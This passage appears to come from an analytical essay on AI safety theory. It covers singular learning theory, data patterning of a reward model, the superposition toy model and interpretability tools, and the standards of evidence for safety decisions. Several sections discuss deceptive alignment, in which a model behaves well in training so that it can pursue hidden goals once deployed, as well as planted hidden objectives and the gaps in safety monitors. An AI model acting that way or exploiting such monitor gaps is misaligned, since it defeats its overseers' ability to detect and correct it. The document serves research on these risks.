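The two-parameter network f(x) = abx triples its input if a = 1 and b = 3, if a = 3 and b = 1, or if a = 30 and b = 0.1. The settings that work form a curve, and no data can distinguish one point on it from another. Classical statistics often assumes that every setting gives a different function, so that one setting is best and the loss rises around it in all directions. Statisticians call a model singular if it breaks this assumption, as neural networks do.

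The learning coefficient, λ, measures how much room a solution leaves for its parameters to vary. As ε shrinks, the volume of parameter settings near the solution whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ. The table gives examples with two parameters, u and v.

| Loss above the minimum | Shape | λ | Volume when ε is 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| u² + v² | bowl | 1 | 100 times smaller |
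| u² | valley, with v free | 1/2 | 10 times smaller |
| u⁴ | flatter valley, with v free | 1/4 | 3.2 times smaller |

The network that triples its input sits in a curved valley, so its λ is 1/2. A bowl with d parameters has a λ of d/2, and each free or nearly free direction lowers it. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) describe λ as the number of bits needed to specify a setting that halves the remaining gap to the best one. A solution with a low λ is simple in the sense that its parameters need less precision.

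### Why more data can change the preferred solution

The theory mostly concerns Bayesian learning, which doesn't settle on one setting of the parameters. It begins with a spread of possible settings and gives each a weight of e^(−nL), where n is the number of data points and L is the setting's average loss on them. The total weight near a solution determines how probable that solution is. One can estimate it in three steps:

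1. The best settings near the solution have loss L, so each has a weight of e^(−nL).
2. Settings with a noticeably higher loss hardly count. If the loss is higher by 10/n, the weight is lower by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000.
3. The volume that counts is therefore roughly the volume within 1/n of the minimum, which is about n^(−λ).

Multiplying the weight by the volume and taking minus the logarithm gives the free energy:

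F ≈ nL + λ log n.

The solution with the lowest free energy is the most probable. Free energy has one term that penalizes errors and another that penalizes complexity, but the error term grows faster as data accumulate.

Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.501 and a λ of 20, and a more accurate one has a loss of 0.500 and a λ of 30. Compared with the more accurate solution, the simple one has an error term that is 0.001n larger and a complexity term that is 10 log n smaller (using natural logarithms).

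| Data points | Extra cost of errors | Saving on complexity | More probable solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 92.1 | simple, by a factor of e^82 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 115.1 | simple, by about 4 million to 1 |
| 117,000 | 117 | 116.7 | about even |
| 130,000 | 130 | 117.8 | accurate, by about 200,000 to 1 |

The preference switches abruptly near n = 117,000. If the loss gap is 0.002 instead of 0.001, it switches near n = 54,500.

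This kind of switch can occur between any two such solutions, but its timing is non-universal, like a critical temperature. To forecast it, a developer would need the loss and λ of a solution that training has not reached yet. The formula also omits smaller terms. If these differ by 10 between the two solutions, the switch in the example moves by about 11,000 data points.

### The safety argument

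*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) uses this result in an argument about alignment, the problem of ensuring that an AI system tries to do what people want. Most of the argument doesn't depend on singular learning theory.

| Premise or conclusion | Does it need the theory? |
|---|---|
| Developers align systems mainly by shaping the training data, including human feedback. | No, this describes current practice. |
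| Networks can perform equally well in training and tests but compute their answers differently. | No, experiments show it. |
| Such networks can behave differently in new situations. | No, experiments show this too. |
| Testing is therefore not enough to assure safety. | No, it follows from the possibility of hidden differences. |
| Training can prefer a simpler, less accurate solution even if the data fully specify the right behaviour. | Yes, the theory supplies the mechanism. |
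| A harmful shortcut can be simpler than the intended behaviour. | Partly. The theory defines "simpler", but somebody has to measure it. |
| Developers must understand how data shape a network's structure and how structure shapes its behaviour. | It needs some theory, but not necessarily this one. |

A small experiment shows that networks can perform equally well but compute their answers differently. Wang and Murfet studied networks that judge whether a string of brackets is correctly nested, as (()()) is. The training data left out strings such as ))((, which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. A network could therefore classify every training example correctly either by checking the nesting or by counting brackets. Both kinds of network emerged from training, and no test drawn from the same data could have distinguished them.

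The claim that training can favor a simpler solution over a more accurate one is more alarming, because it implies that even perfect data might not prevent misalignment. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues present the free energy formula as a proof of concept. That seems right, since it shows how misalignment could arise, without showing that it does. The formula also implies that training will favor the accurate solution once there is enough data. The danger therefore depends on how much data is enough, which nobody can calculate for a chatbot.

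Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider the objection that trial and error has worked so far and will continue to work. They answer that engineers also built early steam engines by trial and error, but accidents followed as pressures rose, and safety came to require thermodynamics. This is a good reason to want a theory of deep learning, but it isn't evidence that singular learning theory is the right one. That evidence would have to come from testing the theory on neural networks, as engineers could test thermodynamics on their engines. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also concede that the understanding needed for safety may prove intractable.

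### Estimating the coefficient in language models

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a large language model, so researchers estimate it by sampling. Starting from the trained parameters, they add random noise while pulling the parameters back towards low loss and towards the starting point. The estimate is the average rise in loss multiplied by n and a temperature factor. In a steep bowl, each parameter adds 1/2 to the estimate, which is the correct value. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reports that such estimates can distinguish models with similar training losses.

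Developmental interpretability, the study of how a network's internal structure forms during training, relies heavily on these estimates. Researchers look for periods when the estimate changes, then try to find out what the network learned. In one case that Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite, small networks learning to fit straight-line relationships from examples in their input first approached a general solution with a low estimated λ, then moved to one with a higher λ that memorized the training tasks. The free energy formula suggests this order.

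The largest test of the estimates concerns compression. A developer can shrink a model by rounding its parameters to a limited number of values, and a solution with more room should tolerate coarser rounding. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Over much of training, the number of bits a model needed to keep its loss within a set tolerance rose linearly with the estimated λ (R² = 0.98). Both quantities increase during training, so some correlation was likely anyway, though a linear relationship is a more specific prediction. Urdshals and colleagues admit that the estimates are sensitive to the sampling settings and probably differ from the true values.

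In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) asked whether the geometry of the loss can identify the parts of a model that do a particular job. They gave Pythia-1B a bracket-completion task at 154 points in its training. They switched off each of its 144 components to see how much the predictions changed, and compared this effect with how steeply the loss rises around the component's parameters. Changes in the two quantities between consecutive points had a median correlation of 0.51. But this was mostly a trend across the whole model, since the correlation was still 0.50 when they replaced each component's own effect with the median effect of all components.

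In the finished model, the estimated λ ranked components by importance fairly well on artificial strings of brackets, with a correlation of 0.64, but the correlation fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural contexts. A developer using these estimates to spot a dangerous capability as it formed would need them to work on ordinary text.

### Steering a model through its data

A stronger test is to use the theory to change what a network learns, which Wang and Murfet call patterning. They measure how λ, or another property of the network, would change if a given training example had more weight, and then adjust the data to move that property in the direction they want.

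In the bracket task, Wang and Murfet added strings that are almost correctly nested, which both rules reject. Their measurements indicated that these strings would raise the λ of the nesting rule and leave that of the counting rule unchanged. They therefore predicted that more networks would learn to count, and all 100 retrained networks did. Wang and Murfet intended a second set of strings to raise the λ of the counting rule, but it lowered λ for both rules, and more for nesting. More networks learned nesting, as intended, but not for the predicted reason.

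In a language model of 3 million parameters, they also targeted the induction circuit, a set of attention heads that continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Removing the relevant tokens from the loss almost entirely prevented the circuit from forming, and giving them two or four times their normal weight made it form sooner.

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) is the most practical application so far. It deals with a reward model, a network that scores answers so that developers can train a chatbot to give better ones. Reward models tend to prefer long and heavily formatted answers. Wang and colleagues trained one with 9 billion parameters, based on Google's Gemma 2, on 74,508 pairs of better and worse answers, then sampled parameter settings near the trained ones. If the loss on a training pair and the loss on part of a benchmark rise and fall together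 across these samples, giving the pair more weight should lower the loss on that part of the benchmark.

After retraining with new weights, the model's accuracy rose from 42.4 to 56.6 per cent on the hard comparisons, in which the worse answer has the more elaborate style. Accuracy fell from 87.6 to 73.6 per cent on the easy comparisons, in which the better answer has the more elaborate style, and overall accuracy hardly changed. The same weights raised accuracy on the hard comparisons by 16.0 and 13.6 points for Gemma models with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters, but by only 2.8 points for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

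The intervention also had a side effect that matters for safety. Some benchmark questions only sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, and a chatbot should answer them. Accuracy on the easy comparisons for these questions fell by 44 points. Wang and colleagues traced the drop to 2,112 training pairs in which the worse answer was a short refusal. Restoring the normal weight of these pairs removed about two-thirds of the drop. The diagnosis was useful, but the same method could in principle have forecast the drop from the new weights before retraining, which would have been a much better test.

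Wang and colleagues write that their method's success was "not a consequence of the theory". The theory describes the response to tiny changes in the data, whereas they changed the weights so much that 5.3 per cent of the pairs had their labels reversed. A rival method that requires no retraining achieved a similar gain of 13.2 points on another reward model. More and better data can produce much larger gains. A reward model with 8 billion parameters, trained on a set of 40 million pairs, scored 93.5 per cent on the hard comparisons.

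None of these experiments predicted a safety failure before anyone had seen it, and there is no known published case of singular learning theory doing so. A simpler method has come closer. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) studied models that become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on narrow data. The models' activations before this fine-tuning could predict how well aligned their answers to particular questions would be afterwards. Zhang and colleagues also varied the training schedule to look for solutions with a similar loss but better alignment, and found no strong ones. Equally good solutions with different behaviour may therefore be harder to reach than the bracket task suggests.

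### Training is not Bayesian sampling

Developers train a network by starting at one point and following the slope of the loss, not by drawing parameters from a Bayesian distribution, so they may end up at a solution that is improbable under the theory. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge this, and Wang and Murfet write that the link between the two processes "remains a hypothesis rather than a theorem".

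Wang and Murfet's best reply is that interventions designed with Bayesian theory had the predicted effects on networks trained in the ordinary way. The bracket experiment supports this reply fairly well. The order in which networks learn things is weaker evidence, because gradient descent alone can produce the same order, as it does in the deep linear networks described earlier.

Changing the starting point can separate the two explanations. When f(x) = abx is trained to triple its input, the product ab takes 1.3 units of time to get halfway to 3 if it starts at 0.001, and 2.5 if it starts at 0.000001. The data, the solutions and their free energies are the same in both cases, so free energy can't explain the extra delay. A similar experiment on a language model could show whether its stages of learning depend on the volume of parameters around each solution that fit almost as well, or on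 the path that training takes.

### How large n has to be

The free energy formula becomes accurate as the number of training examples, n, grows while the number of parameters stays fixed. For a network with billions of parameters, an accurate approximation may require more data than anyone will ever have.

One example is a bowl with a billion directions, whose curvature is 1 in the first direction, 1/4 in the second, 1/9 in the third, and so on. The data begin to constrain a direction when its curvature exceeds about 1/n. If the settings initially follow a bell curve of width 1 in each direction, the sampling method gives a λ of about 78 at n = 10,000 and about 785 at n = 1,000,000. The true value is 500 million, but the estimate levels off there only when n is far above 10^18, and developers train on roughly 10^13 tokens. Before the estimate levels off, the complexity penalty grows like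 the square root of n, much faster than log n, so the formula could be far off about when a switch happens.

Ji and colleagues found signs of this problem in Pythia-1B. The model had no clear gap between constrained and free directions, so the estimate kept growing as they made the sampling more sensitive to small rises in loss. In the region where the model's predictions stay nearly the same, ordinary curvature accounted for almost the whole estimate, and at one typical setting the first correction to it was 0.03 per cent. The standard sampling method left this region, moving each parameter by several times its typical size and changing the model's predictions.

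The research group Timaeus, where Murfet led research, has written that its papers "verify key predictions" of singular learning theory. The experiments on large models support the narrower claim that averages over nearby parameter settings carry information about what a network has learned. These averages are well defined for any amount of data, and physicists use similar ones for systems unrelated to singularities. They can therefore be useful even if the limit formula never applies to a real language model.

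### Which functions get the most room

The AI safety researcher Joar Skalse has raised a different objection, which would apply even if training were perfectly Bayesian and data were unlimited. The theory implies that solutions with a low λ have an advantage, but which functions these are depends on how the network turns parameters into functions. In the one-parameter network f(x) = (3 + θ⁵)x, for example, if the target is to triple the input, the loss near the solution rises only as θ¹⁰, so λ is 1/10. For any other multiple, λ is 1/2. Tripling is no simpler than doubling, but in this design a wider range of θ approximates it closely. An engineer could favour any other multiple in the same way.

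The theory alone therefore can't show whether a harmful shortcut has a lower λ than the behaviour developers want. Developers could measure both, but this requires networks that have already learned each behaviour. Wang and Murfet had such networks for the bracket task, but developers can't take this measurement for a behaviour that no model has yet shown.

Murfet and others from Timaeus have since joined researchers from the UK AI Security Institute to found Resolution, a nonprofit for alignment research. Its founders hope that singular learning theory will show when to intervene in training, but they say it can't determine what the resulting behaviour should be. They hope to prove safety guarantees for training methods rather than for neural networks, under stated assumptions about how training works.

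### Counting arguments for deceptive goals

How much room each solution has also matters in a dispute about deceptive AI. Some researchers fear that training will produce a system that behaves well only so that it will be deployed and can then pursue its own goals. One reason for this fear is a counting argument, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined in detail in 2023. Many goals would give a system this motive to behave well during training, but few match what its developers intended. If every goal that leads to good behaviour in training is about equally likely, the system will probably be deceptive.

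Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected in 2024 that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't generalize. Suppose there are 1,024 possible inputs, each with a correct answer of yes or no, and a network trains on half of them. Then 2^512 functions fit the training half perfectly, and only one of them is right about all the other inputs. Someone who only counted functions would expect the network to do no better than chance on new inputs, yet real networks often do well.

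Defenders of the argument, including Evan Hubinger, replied that one shouldn't count functions as if they were equally likely. Training finds settings of the parameters, and some functions correspond to many more settings than others. For example, if a and b in f(x) = abx are random numbers between −1 and 1, their product is within 0.01 of zero 5.6 per cent of the time, but within 0.01 of 0.5 only 0.7 per cent of the time. This answers the objection about generalization, because the functions that generalize may have the most settings. But it also weakens the original argument, because a large number of deceptive goals is no longer enough to make deception likely.

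In singular learning theory, a modest difference in the learning coefficient λ can outweigh a very large difference in the number of solutions. Among solutions with equal loss, each has a weight of roughly n^(−λ), where n is the number of data points. With a million data points and a thousand deceptive solutions for every honest one, the odds favour deception by 1,000 to 1 if all the solutions have the same λ, but favour honesty by 1,000 to 1 if the honest solution's λ is lower by 1.

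Nobody appears to have measured this difference in a language model. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues note that Hubinger and others have also argued that the likelihood of deceptive alignment depends on the biases of training as well as on which behaviours fit the data. Researchers could train some models to have a hidden goal and compare their estimated λ with that of honest models at the same loss. However, a planted deceptive solution may have much more or much less room than one that training would find unaided.

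## The toy model of superposition and interpretability research

Researchers hope to use the tipping formula and singular learning theory to predict what a network will do or learn. The toy model of superposition has mainly influenced how they look inside a network after training. By 2020, interpretability researchers, who try to work out how networks compute their answers, had noticed that many neurons each respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

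In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built a small network to show one way a single neuron could come to respond to several unrelated features. Their explanation helped persuade much of the field to stop studying neurons one at a time and build a new kind of tool. In 2026, several groups looked at neurons again and found most of them readable.

### Five features in two dimensions

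A feature is a property of the input that a network might keep track of, such as whether a picture contains a floppy ear. The toy network receives a list x of n features, compresses it into a shorter list h of m numbers, and then tries to restore the original:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

W is a matrix of learned numbers, Wᵀ is its transpose (W with rows and columns swapped), b is a list of biases, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W is an m-dimensional vector that represents one feature. In the training data, a feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The loss is the squared error of the restored list, with more weight on the more important features.

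Elhage and colleagues trained such networks with five features and two dimensions. When every feature was always active, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and ignored the rest. At 80 per cent sparsity it kept four, in two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90 per cent it kept all five, and the arrows formed a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition, which means storing more features than there are dimensions. Superposition never improves a network without the ReLU.

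Suppose the arrows have length 1 and only feature 1 is active, at full strength. Its neighbours in the pentagon are 72° away and the other two features are 144° away, so WᵀWx gives the five features the values 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The ReLU removes the negative values, but false readings of 0.31 remain for the two neighbours. A negative bias can remove these too. If the arrows are about 20 per cent longer and every bias is about −0.45, feature 1 comes out as 1 and all the others as 0. However, this makes weak features come out too low, so a feature with a strength of 0.5 comes out as 0.28.

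More serious errors occur when two features are active together. If every arrow has length 1 and the network has no bias, the arrows for features 1 and 3 add up to one that points exactly along feature 2's arrow. The network then outputs 0.62 for feature 2, which is absent, and only 0.19 each for features 1 and 3, which are present.

Overlap does less harm when features are sparse, because such collisions become rare. If each feature is active half the time, an active feature is the only one active in just 6 per cent of cases. This rises to 66 per cent if each feature is active 10 per cent of the time, and to 96 per cent if each is active 1 per cent of the time. Larger spaces also have room for far more features, since the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

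### When sharing a dimension pays

The smallest case, with two features and one dimension, can be worked out by hand. The network can drop one feature and always output its average value. Or it can represent the two features as opposite directions, so that h = x₁ − x₂, and treat a positive h as feature 1 and a negative h as feature 2. Sharing the dimension works perfectly unless both features are active, when they partly cancel.

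If features are equally important and each is active with probability p, dropping one adds p/3 − p²/4 to the expected loss, and having two share a dimension without a bias adds p²/3.

| How often each feature is active | Error if the network drops one | Error if they share |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.098 | 0.270 |
| 50% | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 10% | 0.031 | 0.003 |
| 1% | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

The two losses are equal at p = 4/7, so sharing is better when the features are active less than 57 per cent of the time. If one feature is ten times as important as the other, sharing is better only below 16 per cent. Above that, the network should keep the more important feature and drop the other.

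Elhage and colleagues drew this as a phase diagram, with sparsity on one axis and the relative importance of the second feature on the other. It has three regions, where the network either ignores the second feature, stores it in superposition, or gives it the whole dimension. They trained ten small networks for each point on the diagram and found the same sharp boundaries as in their calculations. The best solution changes abruptly at a boundary because the losses of two solutions cross there.

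The boundaries depend on the data, as non-universal quantities do. If active features always had the value 1 rather than a random value, the threshold in the simple calculation would be 33 per cent instead of 57. The pentagon is also sensitive to the data. When one of the five features was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution dropped it and arranged the other four in two opposite pairs. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the neat shapes were at least partly specific to their toy model. Theorists still study the model. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) considers the case where all features are equally important and distinguishes partial representation, in which the network drops some features even though others overlap, from full representation, in which it keeps them all.

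### From a possibility to a tool

The toy model is itself a trained network, so it established that a network can learn to store more features than it has dimensions. It also showed one way that neurons like the one that responds to both cats and cars could arise. Elhage and colleagues claimed little more than that, and wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

Many researchers nevertheless came to assume that superposition was why neurons in large models looked unreadable. The pentagon doesn't show this, and it doesn't strictly involve neurons. No nonlinear function acts on the two numbers in h, so rotating the whole pentagon leaves every output unchanged, and neither number is special. Elhage and colleagues made this distinction clear, and found that both readable and mixed neurons can form in toy networks. But a toy network can't show which kind a large language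 model has, or whether any mixed neurons in that model have some other cause.

If superposition was the cause, the remedy was to recover the hidden arrows. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to reverse the kind of compression the toy model shows. It takes a vector h from inside a language model, expands it into a much longer list f = ReLU(Eh + c), and rebuilds h as a sum of learned arrows, each multiplied by its entry in f. Training penalizes errors in the rebuilt vector and large entries in f, so only a few entries are active at once. In the pentagon example, the first number in h is positive for three different features, but an ideal sparse autoencoder would have five entries, one for each feature.

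In an early result, Anthropic (2023) used a sparse autoencoder to split a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences and Hebrew text. A human rater who didn't know which were features and which were neurons found the features much easier to interpret. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) then showed that the method also works on a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, using autoencoders with up to 34 million features.

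### How the tools performed

The evidence is mixed on whether the readable features that sparse autoencoders find are the ones a safety team needs. In an exercise that Anthropic ran in 2025, three of four teams uncovered a hidden objective that other researchers had trained into a model, and sparse autoencoders were among the tools they used. But the same year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that a simple linear classifier detected harmful requests better than sparse autoencoders did, and gave sparse autoencoder research lower priority.

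*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) raises a more basic worry. Its title refers to a study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and, using the standard statistics of the time, found "activity" related to human emotions. The paper points out that sparse autoencoders, among other methods, can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. The features found in trained models may still be real, but their plausibility doesn't prove that the model uses them.

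It also became less clear that a second network was needed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely using its own feed-forward neurons as using the features of a sparse autoencoder. On a grammar benchmark, about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour.

### Looking at neurons again

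The strongest challenge to the old view came from Cammarata, a researcher who had helped establish it. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay that the interpretability company Goodfire published in October 2026, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the original examples. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90 per cent of poles had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable, but it used weaker tools and studied an older model.

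The 90 per cent figure is rough, as Cammarata stresses, because it depends on what counts as one job and on which weak activations are included. A neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which readers might count as one job or three.

Cammarata's experiments on image classifiers are more informative because they changed the network. In InceptionV1, where researchers had found the cat and car neuron, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the model with later design improvements but the same size and data, and 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret, so lack of room can't have been the whole problem. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader categories rather than combining unrelated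 things. For example, a small network had one neuron for all cars where a larger one had several for different kinds.

The basic toy model could not have shown this, because its features are independent numbers with nothing in common to group them by. Elhage and colleagues also tested a version in which features came in pairs that always occurred together. When those features were not sparse enough, the network merged each pair into one. The comparison is loose, because two kinds of car are related by similarity rather than by occurring together. Still, the toy model sometimes merged related features instead of packing unrelated ones together.

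*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) studied a Qwen model that sends each token to a few of its many specialized blocks, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations to zero raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents also wrote short descriptions of neurons, which another model used to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, with 95 per cent accuracy. However, the passages where a neuron fired were compared with random text, so a description as loose as "American places" would probably do well for a neuron that detects Colorado. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons respond to unrelated things.

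Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written during a fellowship at Anthropic, examined both what makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B was active for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for a question about the Gospels, where the relevant Gospel was John's. In both cases, the neuron added the word "John". Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

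### What the new findings contradict

These results contradict the assumption that most feed-forward neurons are unreadable mixtures, at least in the open models researchers have examined. They are consistent with the toy model's main result, and one suggests that superposition is common elsewhere in the same networks.

Each layer of a language model reads from a running vector, called the residual stream, and adds its results to it. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 14,336 feed-forward neurons each, or 458,752 in all. Each neuron adds a multiple of its own fixed vector to the stream, which has only 4,096 dimensions. Shone and Dunlap found that these vectors keep roughly the same meaning across most layers. If even one neuron in 100 represented its own concept, the stream would have to represent more concepts than it has dimensions. Readable neurons are therefore consistent with superposition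 in the stream. The stream also resembles the toy model's h more closely than a layer of neurons does.

Linsefors (2026) draws the same division from a different argument in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. Linsefors expects superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greater, but not in the MLP (feed-forward) neurons, because superposition everywhere would create too much interference. This only partly defends the idea, since Linsefors also thinks superposition is not very useful as a concept in practice.

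Other researchers still work from the superposition picture. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, argue that even a perfect list of features would not make a network easy to read. Features that overlap in the stream appear to be connected even when the connection does nothing useful, like the 0.31 between neighbours in the pentagon. They studied such connections in a one-layer language model because researchers had not yet been able to identify specific ones in a trained model of this kind.

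In a direct reply to Goodfire, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. For the model that Tigges and colleagues tested, including a block they had left untouched raises the share from 7.8 per cent to about 18 per cent. These figures show that a person who can read every neuron may still be unable to follow a single step of a large model's reasoning, but they don't show that the neurons are mixtures.

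Facts are also still spread across neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, though these neurons mostly represented related concepts. So a developer who wants to delete dangerous knowledge can't expect to find it in one place.

*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) challenges an assumption that the toy model shares with sparse autoencoders. Both represent a feature as a direction, with the length of the arrow giving its strength. Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths, and two vectors that each steer towards one task but steer towards an unrelated one when added together. The second result is less surprising given the pentagon, where features 1 and 3 together look like feature 2. The first is harder to reconcile with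 the toy model, in which making an arrow longer doesn't turn it into another feature. But Hewitt searched for these vectors, so the experiment shows that a network can treat directions this way, not how often it does so in normal use.

### Funding the research and trusting the tools

The toy model was a good reason to fund research on superposition. It took few resources to study and was fully understood. It also explained something puzzling and suggested looking for hidden directions in real models and testing whether people could interpret them. A mistaken funding decision does relatively little harm, and this research produced useful methods even though the assumption about neurons now looks largely wrong.

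The toy model was a weaker reason to neglect the alternatives. Cammarata recalls that the first published example of superposition, a car feature that seemed to spread into several dog neurons, was the only one Cammarata and Chris Olah showed. Cammarata now thinks they misread it. The toy model could not have exposed that mistake, because it shows what would happen if a network had too many sparse features, not whether InceptionV1 had them. A small grant to repeat the neuron observations with better-designed networks and better tools might have saved several years.

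The toy model would have been a poor reason to trust sparse autoencoders in a safety decision. Researchers choose the toy model's features, so they can check whether a tool recovers them. Nobody has a list of a language model's features, so even when a sparse autoencoder finds 34 million readable ones, researchers can't tell how many it missed. The missed features may well be the rare ones that a monitor for dangerous behaviour needs, because rare features hardly affect the average error. The toy network likewise dropped the rarest of the five features it had arranged in a pentagon.

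Readable neurons don't solve this problem either. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether Goodfire's findings hold on gibberish, malicious prompts, and jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat a model's safety training). A neuron's description might be accurate on ordinary text but inaccurate on these inputs.

Direct tests of each use are better evidence, and their results differ by use. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that single neurons steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do, and help an auditor find behaviours that someone has hidden in a model. They also found that single neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. On this evidence, a developer might reasonably use neurons to investigate a suspicious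 model, but should prefer a trained classifier to filter harmful text.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks to doing research that can help with safety within about 18 months, such as catching misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down. Lindsey gives practical reasons for the shift, including the growing number of real incidents to explain. The relevant evidence for a monitor of such reasoning is how often it catches misbehaviour that researchers have planted and how often it raises a false alarm.

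## From model evidence to a safety decision

How good the evidence has to be depends on what it is used for and how much harm a mistake would do. A monitor that catches nine out of ten planted cases of misbehaviour could be a great help to a researcher choosing which conversations to read, but that catch rate would be a poor reason to release a system that can do serious damage in the case the monitor misses. Philosophers of science have studied how both the use of evidence and the harm from mistakes affect the standard of evidence, mostly with climate models and drug tests in mind.

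### Adequacy for purpose

Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, argues that the makers of a toy model should test whether it is adequate for a particular purpose. Testing whether it is true makes little sense, since they already know that some of its assumptions are false. It can also mislead people, because someone who thinks that one accurate prediction has confirmed the model will tend to trust its other results too, even though these may depend on the false assumptions.

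Parker distinguishes success on one occasion from reliability. A model is adequate in the stronger sense, reliability, if people who use it in a given type of situation are very likely to achieve their purpose. One of Parker's examples is a model of storm surges, the rise in sea level near a hurricane. It would be adequate in this sense for forecasters if they could nearly always use it to predict whether the water at a given place would pass a dangerous level within 48 hours.

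A model used to make decisions must be practical as well as accurate. Researchers in the Netherlands built a model to compare ways of managing water in the Rhine delta until the end of the century. It had to be accurate enough about floods and droughts, fast enough to test many policies, and usable for exploring the options with the people affected. Speed also matters for a safety monitor, because one that needs a minute to judge each sentence can't protect someone in a live conversation. Making it more realistic might make it slower and therefore worse for this purpose.

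Sometimes the way a model is built is enough to rule it out. A climate model whose ocean has no currents can't show how currents will respond to warming. The tipping formula ignores word order, so it is inadequate when that order determines whether a request is dangerous.

A direct test of adequacy is better evidence, but engineers shouldn't wait for a nuclear reactor to leak before testing a model of the leak. They can test it on other materials in other places. Parker warns that they must then allow for the differences, since success over simple terrain is only weak support for using the model at a reactor surrounded by hills. For the same reason, a test on small open language models is weak evidence about a commercial chatbot.

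Climate scientists already judge models by their intended use. According to *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022), they excluded some recent models, or gave them less weight, when estimating future warming but not some other quantities.

### Inductive risk

Evidence never verifies a scientific hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that this decision depends on how serious a mistake would be. We should demand very strong evidence before accepting that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but much weaker evidence is enough to accept that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of such a mistake inductive risk.

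One objection is that scientists don't have to accept any hypothesis. They can report how probable it is and let others decide what to do. Rudner replied that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that this is the right probability. Critics such as Richard Jeffrey were not convinced, and Isaac Levi argued that Rudner had confused deciding what to believe with deciding how to act. Their division of labour is attractive for toy models because a physicist has no special authority to decide how much risk the public should bear. The physicist would report the strength of the evidence, and someone accountable would set the threshold.

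This division is harder to maintain than it looks. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, used studies of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, to argue that the consequences of error matter before anyone calculates a probability, when scientists choose methods and describe their data. In one case, pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which showed cancer. Counting doubtful slides as cancer makes regulators more likely to restrict a harmless dose, while not counting them makes regulators more likely to permit a harmful one.

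Researchers who label chatbot output face the same choice. In one check of the tipping formula, the labels counted garbled sentences as "bad", which may suit a test of whether output deteriorates but would exaggerate how often a chatbot gives dangerous advice. Lusk and Elliott (2022), in *Non-epistemic values and scientific assessment*, suggest judging such choices by their adequacy for purpose, with practical goals included in the purpose from the start. The labels would then have to suit the decision they are meant to inform.

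### When a precaution is worth its cost

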